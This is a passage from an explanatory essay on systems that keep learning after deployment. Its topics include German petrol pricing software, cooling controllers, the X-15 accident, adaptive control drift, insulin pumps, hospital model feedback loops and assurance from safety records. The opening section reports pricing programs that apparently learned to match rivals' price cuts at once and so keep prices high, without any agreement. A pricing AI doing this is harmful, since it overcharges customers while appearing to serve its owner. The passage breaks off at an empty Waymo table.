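In the 2021 draft, adopting the software raised margins by about 9% on average. But the effect depended on the competition:

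| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopted the software | No significant change |
| Two stations, one of which adopted | No change |
| Two stations, both of which adopted | About +38%, or 3.2 cents per litre |

Clark and Ershov report later estimates that margins rose by about 15% on average, and by almost 40% in markets with two or three stations where all of them adopted algorithmic pricing. The published study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), also found that margins in markets this small rose only if every station adopted it.

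If the software had simply become better at predicting demand, a station with no local competitors should have gained as well. The pattern suggests that the programs were competing less with each other. In the draft, margins didn't begin to rise until about a year after every station in a market had adopted the software. This fits computer simulations in which pricing programs learned only slowly to keep prices high.

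The stations' behaviour suggests what the programs may have learned. Where two stations both used the software, each became more likely to cut its price immediately when the other did. Their responses to price rises showed no similar change. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one.

An example with made-up sales figures shows why this would keep prices high. Two stations each sell 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 11.6 cents a litre, so each makes €580. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and its rival takes a day to respond, the first station gains 2,000 litres of the rival's sales and makes 7,000 × 9.6 cents, or €672. If the rival responds within minutes, few drivers have time to switch, and the first station makes only about 5,000 × 9.6 cents, or €480. A program that tries price cuts against a fast rival will keep earning less from them and will eventually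 stop, even without instructions to collude or contact with the other program.

Such a program has become better with experience by its owner's standard, since the owner could test every update and correctly find that profits had gone up. But drivers paid about 4 cents more per litre where both stations had adopted the software, or €2 more for a 50-litre tank. The software may have helped drivers in some respects, because the highest prices came down at stations without local competitors.

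The evidence is indirect, because the researchers had to infer which stations used the software and couldn't see whether rivals used the same program. If they did, its maker might have been pooling their data, which could raise prices in a different way. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the companies. But the results from different kinds of market are consistent with each other, and the delay is hard to explain if the software merely made each station more efficient from the start.

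Economists could study this only because German petrol stations have had to report every price change since 2013. The government introduced the rule to help drivers find low prices and to address worries about tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an agreement. But the same data also lets pricing software track every rival's prices and respond immediately.

Drivers can't easily detect collusion, because high costs can also raise prices, and the stations have little reason to stop it. Competition law may not help either, since in most countries it targets agreements between firms, and two programs can learn to avoid price cuts without making an agreement. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities find out which stations use which software, and consider banning pricing rules that make collusion more likely. Authorities could also test a program against simulated rivals before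 anyone uses it, and flag it if it punishes price cuts to keep prices high. But if the German programs needed about a year to learn this behavior, a short test of a new program would probably find nothing wrong.

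## What systems have learned from physical and clinical measurements

Physical measurements, such as a cooling plant's electricity use, are generally better learning signals than ratings or clicks, because a system can't improve them by flattering people, as a chatbot can with its ratings. Systems that learn from physical measurements tend to have other problems. They may learn little because nothing they measure varies enough, or they may misinterpret a measurement that their own earlier actions have changed.

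### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016, Google began using a program that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in its data centres. Staff checked each recommendation and made the change themselves, which they said took too much effort. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a newer version that changes the settings directly. It repeats four steps every five minutes:

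1. It takes readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect temperature and future energy use.
3. It discards combinations that would break a safety limit, and those whose effects it can't predict with confidence.
4. It sends the best remaining combination to the data centre, where a local control system checks it against a second list of limits before acting.

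If the controller breaks a limit anyway, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state. Staff can also switch the cooling to fixed rules at any time. Similar run-time limits protect aircraft. Google also confined the controller to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety.

Gamble and Gao report that the savings grew from 12% when the controller took over to around 30% nine months later, while its training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. One operator remarked that AI, unlike rules, gets better over time.

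The baseline is the plants' efficiency before AI control, so any other change during those months could have affected the figure. The period, September 2017 to July 2018, included a winter, and the operator's own example of learning was that the system had used winter weather to make colder water than normal. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the winter and not from the learning. A controller doesn't always need months of data. In *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control*, Lu, Ryu and colleagues (2018) report that a separate Google system learned to regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor in a few hours.

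### A fairer comparison in two buildings

Cooling an ordinary building is harder, because demand changes as people come and go. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a controller called BCOOLER at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. BCOOLER ran the chillers, which are refrigeration machines that cool water for air conditioning. The researchers' partner Trane Technologies, which supplies building controls, provided a set of fixed rules for comparison.

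BCOOLER and the rules controlled the cooling on alternate days for three months at each site. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's effects could still linger. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and similar demand for cooling. BCOOLER used 9% less energy than the rules at the university and 13% less at the other building, while keeping people about as comfortable. Trane had tuned its rules before the trials, so an average building might save more.

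*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these trials as reinforcement learning but leaves out Google's data centres, because it found no public primary source that establishes what kind of controller Google used. The design of the comparison matters more here than whether a system counts as reinforcement learning, because alternating days rule out most of the explanations that the data-centre figures leave open.

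BCOOLER retrains every day on data up to the day before. To choose its settings, it considers about 100,000 combinations every five minutes. Ten neural networks, each trained from a different random starting point, predict a combination's energy use and its effect on 24 measurements that should stay within limits. When the ten disagree, BCOOLER treats the prediction as uncertain. It keeps a combination only if, for every upper limit,

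predicted value + spread ≤ limit

where the spread is the standard deviation of the ten predictions. If the water must stay at or below 45°F, a setting that should produce 44°F passes when the spread is 0.5° and fails when it is 1.5°.

BCOOLER then usually picks the combination with the lowest sum of predicted energy use and spread. Suppose setting A is predicted to use 500 kilowatts with a spread of 40, and setting B is predicted to use 515 with a spread of 10. BCOOLER would pick B, because its sum is 525 and A's is 540. About 5% of the time, BCOOLER explores by subtracting the spread instead. A's score is then 460 and B's is 505, so BCOOLER is more likely to try A. If no combination satisfies all the limits, Trane's rules take over.

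BCOOLER had to explore because the old records contained almost no information about how the settings affected energy use. Trane's rules had left many settings unchanged throughout. A network trained on those records could predict energy use well from the weather and demand alone, so it ignored the settings and was no use for choosing them.

The engineers caught this by writing down a few dozen relationships they knew should hold, such as energy use rising when too many chillers run at low demand. They came to decide whether to deploy a new model mainly by how well it reproduced these relationships. They also discarded the data from Trane's rules, although there was about ten times as much of it, and trained the networks only on data from BCOOLER's own choices, which were more varied.

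BCOOLER also learned to compensate for a sensor that was out of calibration. The water had to read 45°F or lower on the plant's main sensor, but one chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher. BCOOLER set that chiller to 47°F, which brought the main sensor's reading to 45°F. This was correct only if the main sensor was accurate. Otherwise, BCOOLER would have learned to deliver water that was too warm, and the meter would still have shown lower electricity use.

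The savings grew during the trials, as they had in the data centres. Luo and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: more data, software fixes along the way, and cooler autumn weather. BCOOLER did best in cool weather and at low demand, when the machines had capacity to spare, so the season alone could have increased the savings. To measure how much the learning contributed, the researchers needed to run an early, frozen copy of BCOOLER alongside the current one, but they didn't have time. The trials are therefore only weak evidence that a learned controller keeps getting better, though they are good evidence that it can beat fixed rules.

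### The X-15's self-adjusting controller

Aircraft engineers tried self-adjusting controllers long before anyone used neural networks for cooling. The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew at more than six times the speed of sound and reached 354,200 feet, or 108 kilometres. At that height the air is so thin that moving a control surface has almost no effect, while lower down the same movement could throw the plane about. The controller's gain, which is how far it moves the surfaces for a given error, therefore had to change greatly within one 12-minute flight.

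One of the three X-15s had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. It didn't measure the air. It raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, which meant that the plane was on the verge of instability, and then lowered it. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, express the rule as a warning signal:

warning signal = size of the oscillation − permitted size

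The gain falls when the signal is positive and rises when it is negative.

The X-15's adaptive flight control system worked well for years. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that it was highly reliable over 65 flights and that handling improved most during re-entry, when conditions changed most. The engineers did not need precise knowledge of the plane's aerodynamics to design it. But stray signals, and even the pilot's commands, could lower the system's gain at bad moments. At other times the gain rose above the critical level and the plane's motions grew.

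On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took this X-15 up for its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct what went wrong in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. About a minute after launch, sparks from the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbed the plane's electrical system. Warning lights came on, and the nose began to drift right. Near the top of the climb, Adams switched to manual control of the small rockets that steer the plane in thin air, but the evidence suggests he forgot to turn off the MH-96. Ground control kept telling him he was in good shape.

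At 10:34:01 Adams reported a spin. The plane came out of it half a minute later, upside down and diving. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began swinging the control surfaces back and forth to their limits as fast as they could move. The plane started to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams was killed.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the forces from this oscillation destroyed the plane, but that the accident began with the experiment, which nobody had properly tested. They also conclude that the plane could very likely have recovered if ground control had called off the mission at the first signs of trouble. The controller was therefore one cause among several. It had a known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain, and its design allowed its failures to interfere with the pilot.

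The way the system adapted made that tendency more dangerous. In thin air it normally raised the gain to its maximum, because the control surfaces had so little effect that no oscillation appeared. The lack of oscillation there was no evidence that the same gain would be safe at lower altitudes.

Dydek and colleagues simulated the accident by assuming that the electrical fault had made one control surface 80% less effective. The simulated plane drifted off its heading, dived and oscillated much as the real one had, but unlike the real one it never came out of its spin. They then gave the simulated plane a modern adaptive controller with a mathematical guarantee of stability, and it completed the manoeuvre. They say that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. This claim is too strong, because they tested the controller against a fault they had chosen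 themselves, and the guarantee covers only the kinds of fault included in their equations.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reports that, as of 2014, this was the only aerospace accident to have killed someone aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. Engineers have kept using adaptive control. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes an adaptive controller for a large rocket, the Space Launch System, that borrows from the X-15's design.

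### How a controller drifts in calm conditions

Projects like the X-15 led to a mathematical theory of adaptive control, and engineers discovered that a controller can also go wrong while everything seems calm. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the basic update law to a rule proposed in 1958. In its later form it is:

rate of change of the setting = − learning speed × error × signal

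d*θ*/d*t* = −*k* · *e* · *φ*

Here *θ* is the setting that the controller adjusts, *e* is the difference between what the plane does and what it should do, and *φ* is a signal chosen by the designer, often the measurement that *θ* multiplies. The 1958 rule could become unstable if the delay between measuring an error and correcting the setting was too long. By the 1970s engineers could prove that better versions were stable if their equations had the right form and only the numbers in them were unknown.

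Suppose a controller has to keep a plane's wings level. It pushes with a force of *θ* times the measured roll rate, *y*, so a negative *θ* pushes against the roll and a more negative one pushes harder. The roll rate should be zero, so the error is simply *y*. The signal is also *y*, and the law becomes:

d*θ*/d*t* = −*k* · *y*²

A square is never negative, so *θ* can only go down. Suppose the plane is steady, but the sensor is typically wrong by 0.1 degrees per second in one direction or the other. Then *y*² averages 0.01, and if *k* is 1, *θ* falls by 0.01 every second. If it starts at −5, it reaches −20 after 25 minutes. If the machinery that moves the control surfaces is too slow for such a strong push, the plane will then begin to shake.

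The drift continues because level flight provides almost no information about *θ*. The plane flies just as steadily at −15 as at −5, so nothing corrects the setting. More varied commands would help, because a wrong setting would then cause errors that the system could use to correct it. Engineers call inputs that vary enough for this "persistently exciting".

In a 1985 paper, Charles Rohrs and colleagues simulated standard adaptive controllers on simple systems that included a small, fast-reacting part missing from the designers' equations. Certain rapidly varying commands, or even a small persistent disturbance, could make the controller's settings grow until the system became unstable. The earlier proofs were correct for the simplified systems they covered, but every real system has parts that the equations leave out.

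Engineers have found several repairs. One is a dead zone, which stops the learning while the error is small. If the controller in the example ignored any reading below 0.3 degrees per second, noise of 0.1 would rarely move *θ*, but the controller would also stop learning from real errors below 0.3.

Leakage constantly pulls the setting back towards a default value, *θ*₀:

d*θ*/d*t* = −*k* · *e* · *φ* − *σ*(*θ* − *θ*₀)

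With a default of −5 and a leakage rate *σ* of 0.001, the pull cancels the drift when *θ* reaches −15, safely short of −20. However, during long quiet periods the controller gradually loses settings it had learned correctly.

Engineers can also set fixed bounds, such as keeping *θ* between −15 and −1, but this works only if they know a safe range in advance. This is the original form of the bounded update. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare these modified laws to regularisation in machine learning, which discourages extreme weights.

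Another approach is to disturb the system on purpose. In 1960, the engineer A. A. Feldbaum argued that a controller facing uncertainty must both probe the system and act cautiously, and that too much of either interferes with the other. BCOOLER's 5% of exploratory choices are such probes. The shop's refund agent would need them too, because if it approves every doubtful refund, it will never learn which customers would have accepted a polite refusal.

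### Insulin pumps that adjust to the wearer

People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin. Too little leaves their blood glucose high, and too much can make it dangerously low. The Omnipod 5 is a small insulin pump that sticks to the skin and works with a glucose sensor. According to *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*, the wearer replaces the pump every three days and can set a glucose target only between 110 and 150 mg/dL, in steps of 10.

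*Closed-loop therapy*, a review of automated insulin delivery systems, describes adjustments on two timescales. The Omnipod 5 reacts every five minutes, predicting glucose over the next hour and giving tiny doses of insulin to keep it near the target. It learns between pods, when it recalculates the background rate of insulin from the wearer's recent total daily dose. No one therefore has to reprogram the pump as the wearer's insulin needs change over months, but the pump can't change its own glucose target.

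Doctors usually judge these systems by time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The table combines the trials in *Closed-loop therapy* with the one in *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, in which 36 people spent two weeks on their usual treatment and then two weeks on the Omnipod 5.

| Group | Comparison | Omnipod 5 | Three-month extension |
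|---|---|---|---|
| Children, first outpatient study | 51% (usual treatment) | 65% (last five days) | – |
| Adults, randomised trial | 44% (control group) | 61% | – |
| Children, trial without a control group | 52% (before) | 68% | 66% |
| Teenagers and adults, trial without a control group | 64% (before) | 74% | 73% |

The pump clearly does better than earlier treatment. The randomised trial is the best evidence, because patients were assigned to the pump at random. But time in range didn't rise further during the extensions, and children in the first study had already gained 14 points within two weeks. Most of the benefit seems to arrive almost at once, though the comparison is rough because these are different groups of people.

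Longer records fit this pattern. *Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control* followed about 100 people for a year. Their time in range had improved at three months and stayed better up to 12 months, while their total daily insulin didn't change significantly. Stimson, Strachan and colleagues (2025) found in *Impact of Omnipod 5 automated insulin delivery on continuous glucose monitoring metrics* that time in range among adults in Edinburgh was 16% higher after about six months than on their previous treatment.

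The largest set of records in *Closed-loop therapy* covers nearly 70,000 users over 12 months. The median time in range was 61% for users aged 2 to 17 and 66% for adults, and both groups spent only about 1% of the time with low glucose. This is reassuring about safety in ordinary use, but without baseline figures, the records can't show whether anyone's glucose control improved.

Adaptation may be useful even when results don't improve, because it may be what stops them from getting worse. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New‐Onset Type 1 Diabetes* reports that newly diagnosed children aged 6 to 11 used 10.8 units of insulin a day in their first month on the Omnipod 5 and 12.6 in their third, a rise of 17%. A pump with a fixed background rate might not have kept up with that increase. A trial comparing the two pumps would show how much the adaptation helps.

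The pump learns partly from its own past decisions, so if it gave too much insulin for three days, the next pod could start at too high a rate. But the glucose sensor soon shows the result and the pump can then give less, which leaves little time for an error to compound.

### Hospital models that learn from patients they helped

Hospitals use risk models to predict which patients will deteriorate or die, so that doctors can treat them sooner. A model may need retraining on recent records as conditions change, but if its alerts have helped patients, those records no longer show what would have happened without the alerts.

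Suppose 1,000 patients have a certain pattern of test results, and 400 of them would die with ordinary care. A model trained on old records estimates their risk of death at 40%, and it alerts doctors whenever the risk is above 30%. The doctors treat these patients early, and only 200 die. The hospital then retrains the model on the new records, in which only 20% of these patients died, so its estimate falls to 20%. The alerts and the early treatment stop, and 400 of the next 1,000 patients die. Retraining on those deaths brings the alerts back. Each version's estimate matches the death rate in its training records but is wrong for the next group of patients.

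Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated such effects in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023). They used records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston, and varied how often doctors acted on the alerts and how well the treatment worked. They set each version of a model that predicted deaths to catch 90% of them. After one round of retraining, the model's specificity, the share of survivors it correctly cleared, fell by between 9% and 39%. If those are percentage points, the model would raise between 81 and 351 extra false alarms for every 900 survivors.

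One model can also distort the data used to train another. In the simulation, when the hospital introduced a kidney-injury model and later trained a model to predict deaths, the second model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower. When both ran together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The size of the effect at any particular hospital is uncertain because the simulation covered only yes-or-no predictions from tables of intensive-care data, and real hospitals rarely know how often doctors follow an alert or how much it helps.

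Retraining can work well when nobody has acted on the predictions. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* used past records to simulate five years of forecasting which children in an emergency department would need a bed. It scored the forecasts by the chance that a child who was admitted had a higher predicted risk than one who wasn't, so guessing would score 0.5. From 2019 to 2024, the score fell from 0.852 to 0.799 for a fixed model and from 0.851 to 0.838 for one retrained every week. The fixed model's average error in the daily number of beds rose from 2.7 to 10.6, while the retrained model's fell from 2.5 to 1.8. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* found a smaller benefit over six years, with an average score of 0.893 for a model retrained every six months and 0.875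 for a fixed one.

A hospital can't adopt a general rule of always retraining its models or always leaving them alone. It needs to know whether a model became less accurate because the patients changed or because doctors acted on its predictions and prevented the harm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, the blood pressure never falls, and the model appears to have exaggerated the risk. If the hospital retrains the model to correct this apparent error, it may be "updating away useful signals", in the words of *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*.

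### When repeated retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which this kind of loop stabilizes. The paper calls a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. In one of its examples, a bank expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let *θ* stand for the model, and let *D*(*θ*) stand for the data that result when people act on its predictions. In each round, the developer picks the model with the lowest average error on the data that the previous model produced:

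*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* that minimises the average of ℓ(*Z*; *θ*), with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*ₜ)

where ℓ measures the error on one case, *Z*. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges to a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ* ÷ *β*

*ε* is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. *γ* is the minimum upward curvature of the average error around the best model, so a larger *γ* means the data identify that model more clearly. *β* limits how quickly the slope of the error can change as the model or the data change. When the error is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, *γ* and *β* are both 2. The condition is then that *ε* is less than 1, which means the outcome must move by less than the prediction did.

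Suppose the bank predicts a single default rate of *θ* per cent for a group of borrowers, and the actual rate is then 10 + *eθ* per cent. Each extra point of predicted risk raises the actual rate by *e* points, through higher interest. After each round, the bank sets its next prediction to the rate it has just observed.

| Round of refitting | Prediction if *e* = 0.5 | Prediction if *e* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
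| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 53.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 |
| 6 | 19.7 | 99.3 |

When *e* is 0.5, the prediction's distance from 20 halves each round. A prediction of 20 is correct, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. When *e* is 1.2, each increase is 20% larger than the one before. By the sixth round the bank expects nearly everyone to default, and its interest rates have caused nearly that many defaults.

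The first two rounds don't look very different, so a bank that watched only those might not notice the danger. It would do better to estimate *e* by offering similar borrowers different interest rates and measuring how much their default rates differed.

Perdomo and colleagues show that if any of the assumptions fails, retraining never settles in some cases. The hospital with the 30% threshold is one such case. Changing the predicted risk from 29% to 31% halves the death rate, so a small change in the model causes a large change in the data. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which the model alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

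Even without a sharp threshold, a hospital's predictions could swing. Suppose doctors do more for patients as the predicted risk *θ* rises, so that the death rate is 60 − 1.2*θ* per cent. Starting from a prediction of 30%, retraining gives 24%, then 31.2%, 22.6% and 32.9%, and the swings keep growing. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining converges in more cases when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. If this hospital trained each new version on an equal mix of the last two rounds, its predictions would go from 30% to 24%, 27.6%, 29.0% and 26.0%, and settle at about 27.3%. For the bank with *e* at 1.2, the same mix would slow the growth in its predictions but not stop it.

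A stable model can still be a bad one. When *e* is 0.5, the bank ends up with perfect predictions and a default rate of 20%, twice what it would have been if its predictions hadn't raised anyone's interest rate. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a stable model is close to the one with the lowest prediction error, but low prediction error doesn't guarantee a good outcome for borrowers.

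In medicine, a prediction model can be accurate and still contribute to patients' deaths. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients who a model predicts will die, more of those patients will die, and the model will look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* identifies which models cause this harm while remaining accurate. It also finds that a model that becomes worse at distinguishing higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones may be helping them. An update rule that accepts only more accurate versions could therefore keep the harmful model and reject the helpful one.

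Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* recommends that hospitals record which patients' care a prediction has influenced. Developers could then retrain on the patients whose care wasn't influenced, or try to estimate what would have happened without the alert. But the patients whom no alert affected are mostly the ones the model rated as low risk, so their data contain little information about patients in danger. The hospital could get better data by withholding some alerts at random, just as BCOOLER sometimes tries a setting whose effect is uncertain. But a missing alert could lead to a patient's death, whereas a poor setting wastes a few minutes of electricity, so a hospital could justify withholding alerts only where it doesn't yet know whether they help.

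## Does a safety record still count after the system changes?

People often trust a system because it has gone a long time without a serious failure, so it matters how much of that record still applies after the system changes. A hospital that retrains its risk model after five safe years has to decide how much those years count as evidence that the new version is safe. The shop faces the same question every time its refund agent saves a note.

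### What a clean record supports

Suppose an agent fails on a proportion *p* of its tasks, and one failure doesn't make another more or less likely. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without failing is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A high failure rate would make a long clean record very unlikely. Statisticians usually look for the *p* at which the chance of such a record drops to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

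*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If an agent completes *n* tasks without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 3 ÷ *n*. This is called the rule of three. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, the limit is 0.1%, because an agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of getting that far. A single failure in the record raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ *n*.

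The rule assumes that someone would have noticed a failure, that future tasks will resemble past ones, and that the system stayed the same throughout. If a developer replaces each version after 10,000 tasks, no version's own record can support a limit below 0.03%, even if the product has been on sale for ten years. When Cursor replaces a version of Composer after five hours, it has at most five hours of evidence about that version.

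Strictly speaking, an agent that saves a note after every case becomes a new version each time, and each version has a record of one case. One success rules out only failure rates above 95%. Most notes change very little, so it seems silly to treat the shop's agent as new after every note, but it is hard to say when it does become a new version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raises the same question about a model that has learned from a million conversations, or ten million, and says there is no natural boundary.

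Small risks also add up. If each update has an independent 1% chance of adding a serious fault, the chance that 100 updates add at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An agent updated weekly would receive 100 updates in less than two years, and its record from before a bad update would still look perfect.

### The limits of testing

Software engineers were worrying about this long before AI agents. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what someone can conclude from watching a program run if they know nothing else about it. If it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, then:

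chance of another *t* hours without failure = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. That assurance is useful for an office program but far too weak for an aircraft, whose critical systems are supposed to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. This target is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 planes that met it exactly would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. But for even a 50% chance of running for a billion hours without failing, the program would first have to be observed doing so for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

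Knowing how carefully engineers built the program helps, but most of the assessor's confidence then has to come from that knowledge. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor wants an even chance that a program will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000. The assessor would essentially have to believe the program had that chance before the test began.

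Fixing a fault can make a program less reliable, though engineers usually expect the opposite. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the damage a bad fix could do, so the only way to be confident in a fix seems to be to run the program for a long time afterwards. They also cite evidence that some large programs reach a point where a fix is as likely to reduce their reliability as to improve it. The failure-fixing model of the shop's agent had the same problem once only rare faults remained.

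A long run of good updates is less reassuring than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a similar argument, about a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its projects. If we had no idea beforehand how often the method worked, the chance that it will work next time is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Applied to updates, the formula gives about a 1% chance that the next one is bad after 100 good ones. This is the same risk per update that gave a 63% chance of a serious fault over the next 100.

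Littlewood and Strigini recommend making changes small, keeping interactions between parts simple, and making safety monitors as independent of the main system as possible. They also suggest designing the surroundings so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. Under British guidance for nuclear plants at the time, assessors were never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. The shop's £50 cap likewise means that its agent doesn't need to be extremely reliable. The shop also needs much less proof than an airline. It could show a failure rate below 0.1% with about nine days of cases, provided the agent didn't change during that time.

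### What an old version can lend a new one

Discarding the old record after every change wastes information. Engineers in many industries argue instead that a new system is no worse than the one it replaces. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) give two examples in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. French railway law requires a change to leave safety "at least equivalent", and US rules let a company sell a medical device if it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

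They then calculate how much the argument is worth. Suppose an assessor knows that the old version's failure rate is *a* and has confidence *c* that the new version is no worse. The highest failure rate the assessor should expect is:

1 − *c*(1 − *a*)

If the old agent failed on 0.1% of tasks and the shop is 99% sure that an update did no harm, the new agent's chance of failing on a task is, at worst, about 1.1%, eleven times the old rate. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% chance that the update did harm, because the shop can't yet rule out that the new agent would then fail every time. A quick test would rule out anything that bad, so even a short record of the new version is very valuable.

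*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless car would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe, by the rule of three. The paper's method lets an assessor use other evidence, such as a careful check of the car's emergency-stop system. The assessor states a few beliefs that this evidence can justify, and the calculation assumes the worst case consistent with them. If the assessor is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough.

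Suppose the car then drives those 69 million miles without a death, and the company updates its software. The number of further miles the new version needs depends on how sure the assessor is that the update did no harm:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

Only the new version's miles can show whether the update went wrong, because the old version drove its miles before the update existed. At 80% confidence, the new version needs far more miles than the old one did, partly because the strong belief about safety applied to the old design.

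Suppose an assessor knows only that replacements of this kind turn out no worse than the original four times out of five. Beyond some point, more safe miles by the original make the assessor less sure of the replacement. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) explain why in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. If the original drives billions of miles without a death, it must be exceptionally safe, and a replacement could easily be worse. In the worst case, the one replacement in five that is worse always follows an exceptionally safe original.

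The oddity disappears if the update would probably be an improvement no matter how safe the old version was. An example is adding an independent safety monitor to a system and leaving the rest alone. The old record then always helps, but only up to a limit. Suppose the new version has completed *m* tasks without failing, the highest acceptable failure rate is *r*, and the developers were aiming for a lower rate, *g*. However long the old version's clean record is, the confidence it guarantees in the new version approaches:

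*c*(1 − *g*)ᵐ ÷ [*c*(1 − *g*)ᵐ + (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*)ᵐ]

When the new version has no record of its own, *m* is zero and the formula reduces to *c*. So if the shop is 99% sure that an update did no harm, even a century of perfect work by the old agent can make it at most 99% sure that the new agent is safe enough. With *r* at 0.1% and *g* at 0.01%, 1,000 clean tasks by the new agent would raise that confidence to 99.6%, and 3,000 would raise it to 99.9%.

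This result helps a company that occasionally adds a safety feature more than one whose agent learns all the time. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that a change meant to improve a car's performance need not improve its safety, and most of what the shop's agent saves is about closing cases. They leave the problem of many successive changes to future work, and a rough calculation suggests it will be hard. If the shop is 99% sure that each of 100 updates did no harm, and the doubts are independent, it can be only about 37% sure that none of them did.

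A record also loses value when the system stays the same but its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a driverless car with a clean winter record that will now drive in the same city in summer. Summer has fewer dangerous conditions, and the assessor is 90% sure that it is no riskier than winter. Even so, in this example 1,000 winter driving situations without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

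Companies can't drive hundreds of millions of miles before they sell anything, so they usually start with a few cars and add more as the record grows. The computer scientist Peter Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping". According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), they consider it inevitable and offer a way to limit the risk at each stage. Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows why the stages should be small. After 10 million miles without a serious failure, someone with no other information should expect a 91% chance of driving the next million without one, but only a 50% chance for the next 10 million. The shop could do the same with its agent by giving each new version 100 cases, then 1,000, then all of them.

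### Waymo's record and its recalls

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, has one of the longest records of any AI system that works in public. Its cars learn between releases, as the company uses what the fleet encounters to develop new software and then sends it to the cars. In September 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. Compared with human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas, the cars had been in 82% fewer crashes that injured someone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, regardless of fault. Waymo puts the difference in injury crashes at 841, which implies that its cars were in about 185 instead of about 1,025.

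Chance can't explain a gap that large. Quartz (2026) reports that the research behind Waymo's earlier figures was peer reviewed and that the company reports its crash data to federal authorities. It also mentions analysts' objection that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

The figures are less informative about whether the cars are still improving. The table adds two earlier updates, from Waymo's post on its first 170 million miles and Waymo (2026).

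| Miles covered | Fewer crashes with serious injury or death | Fewer crashes with any injury |
|---|---|---|
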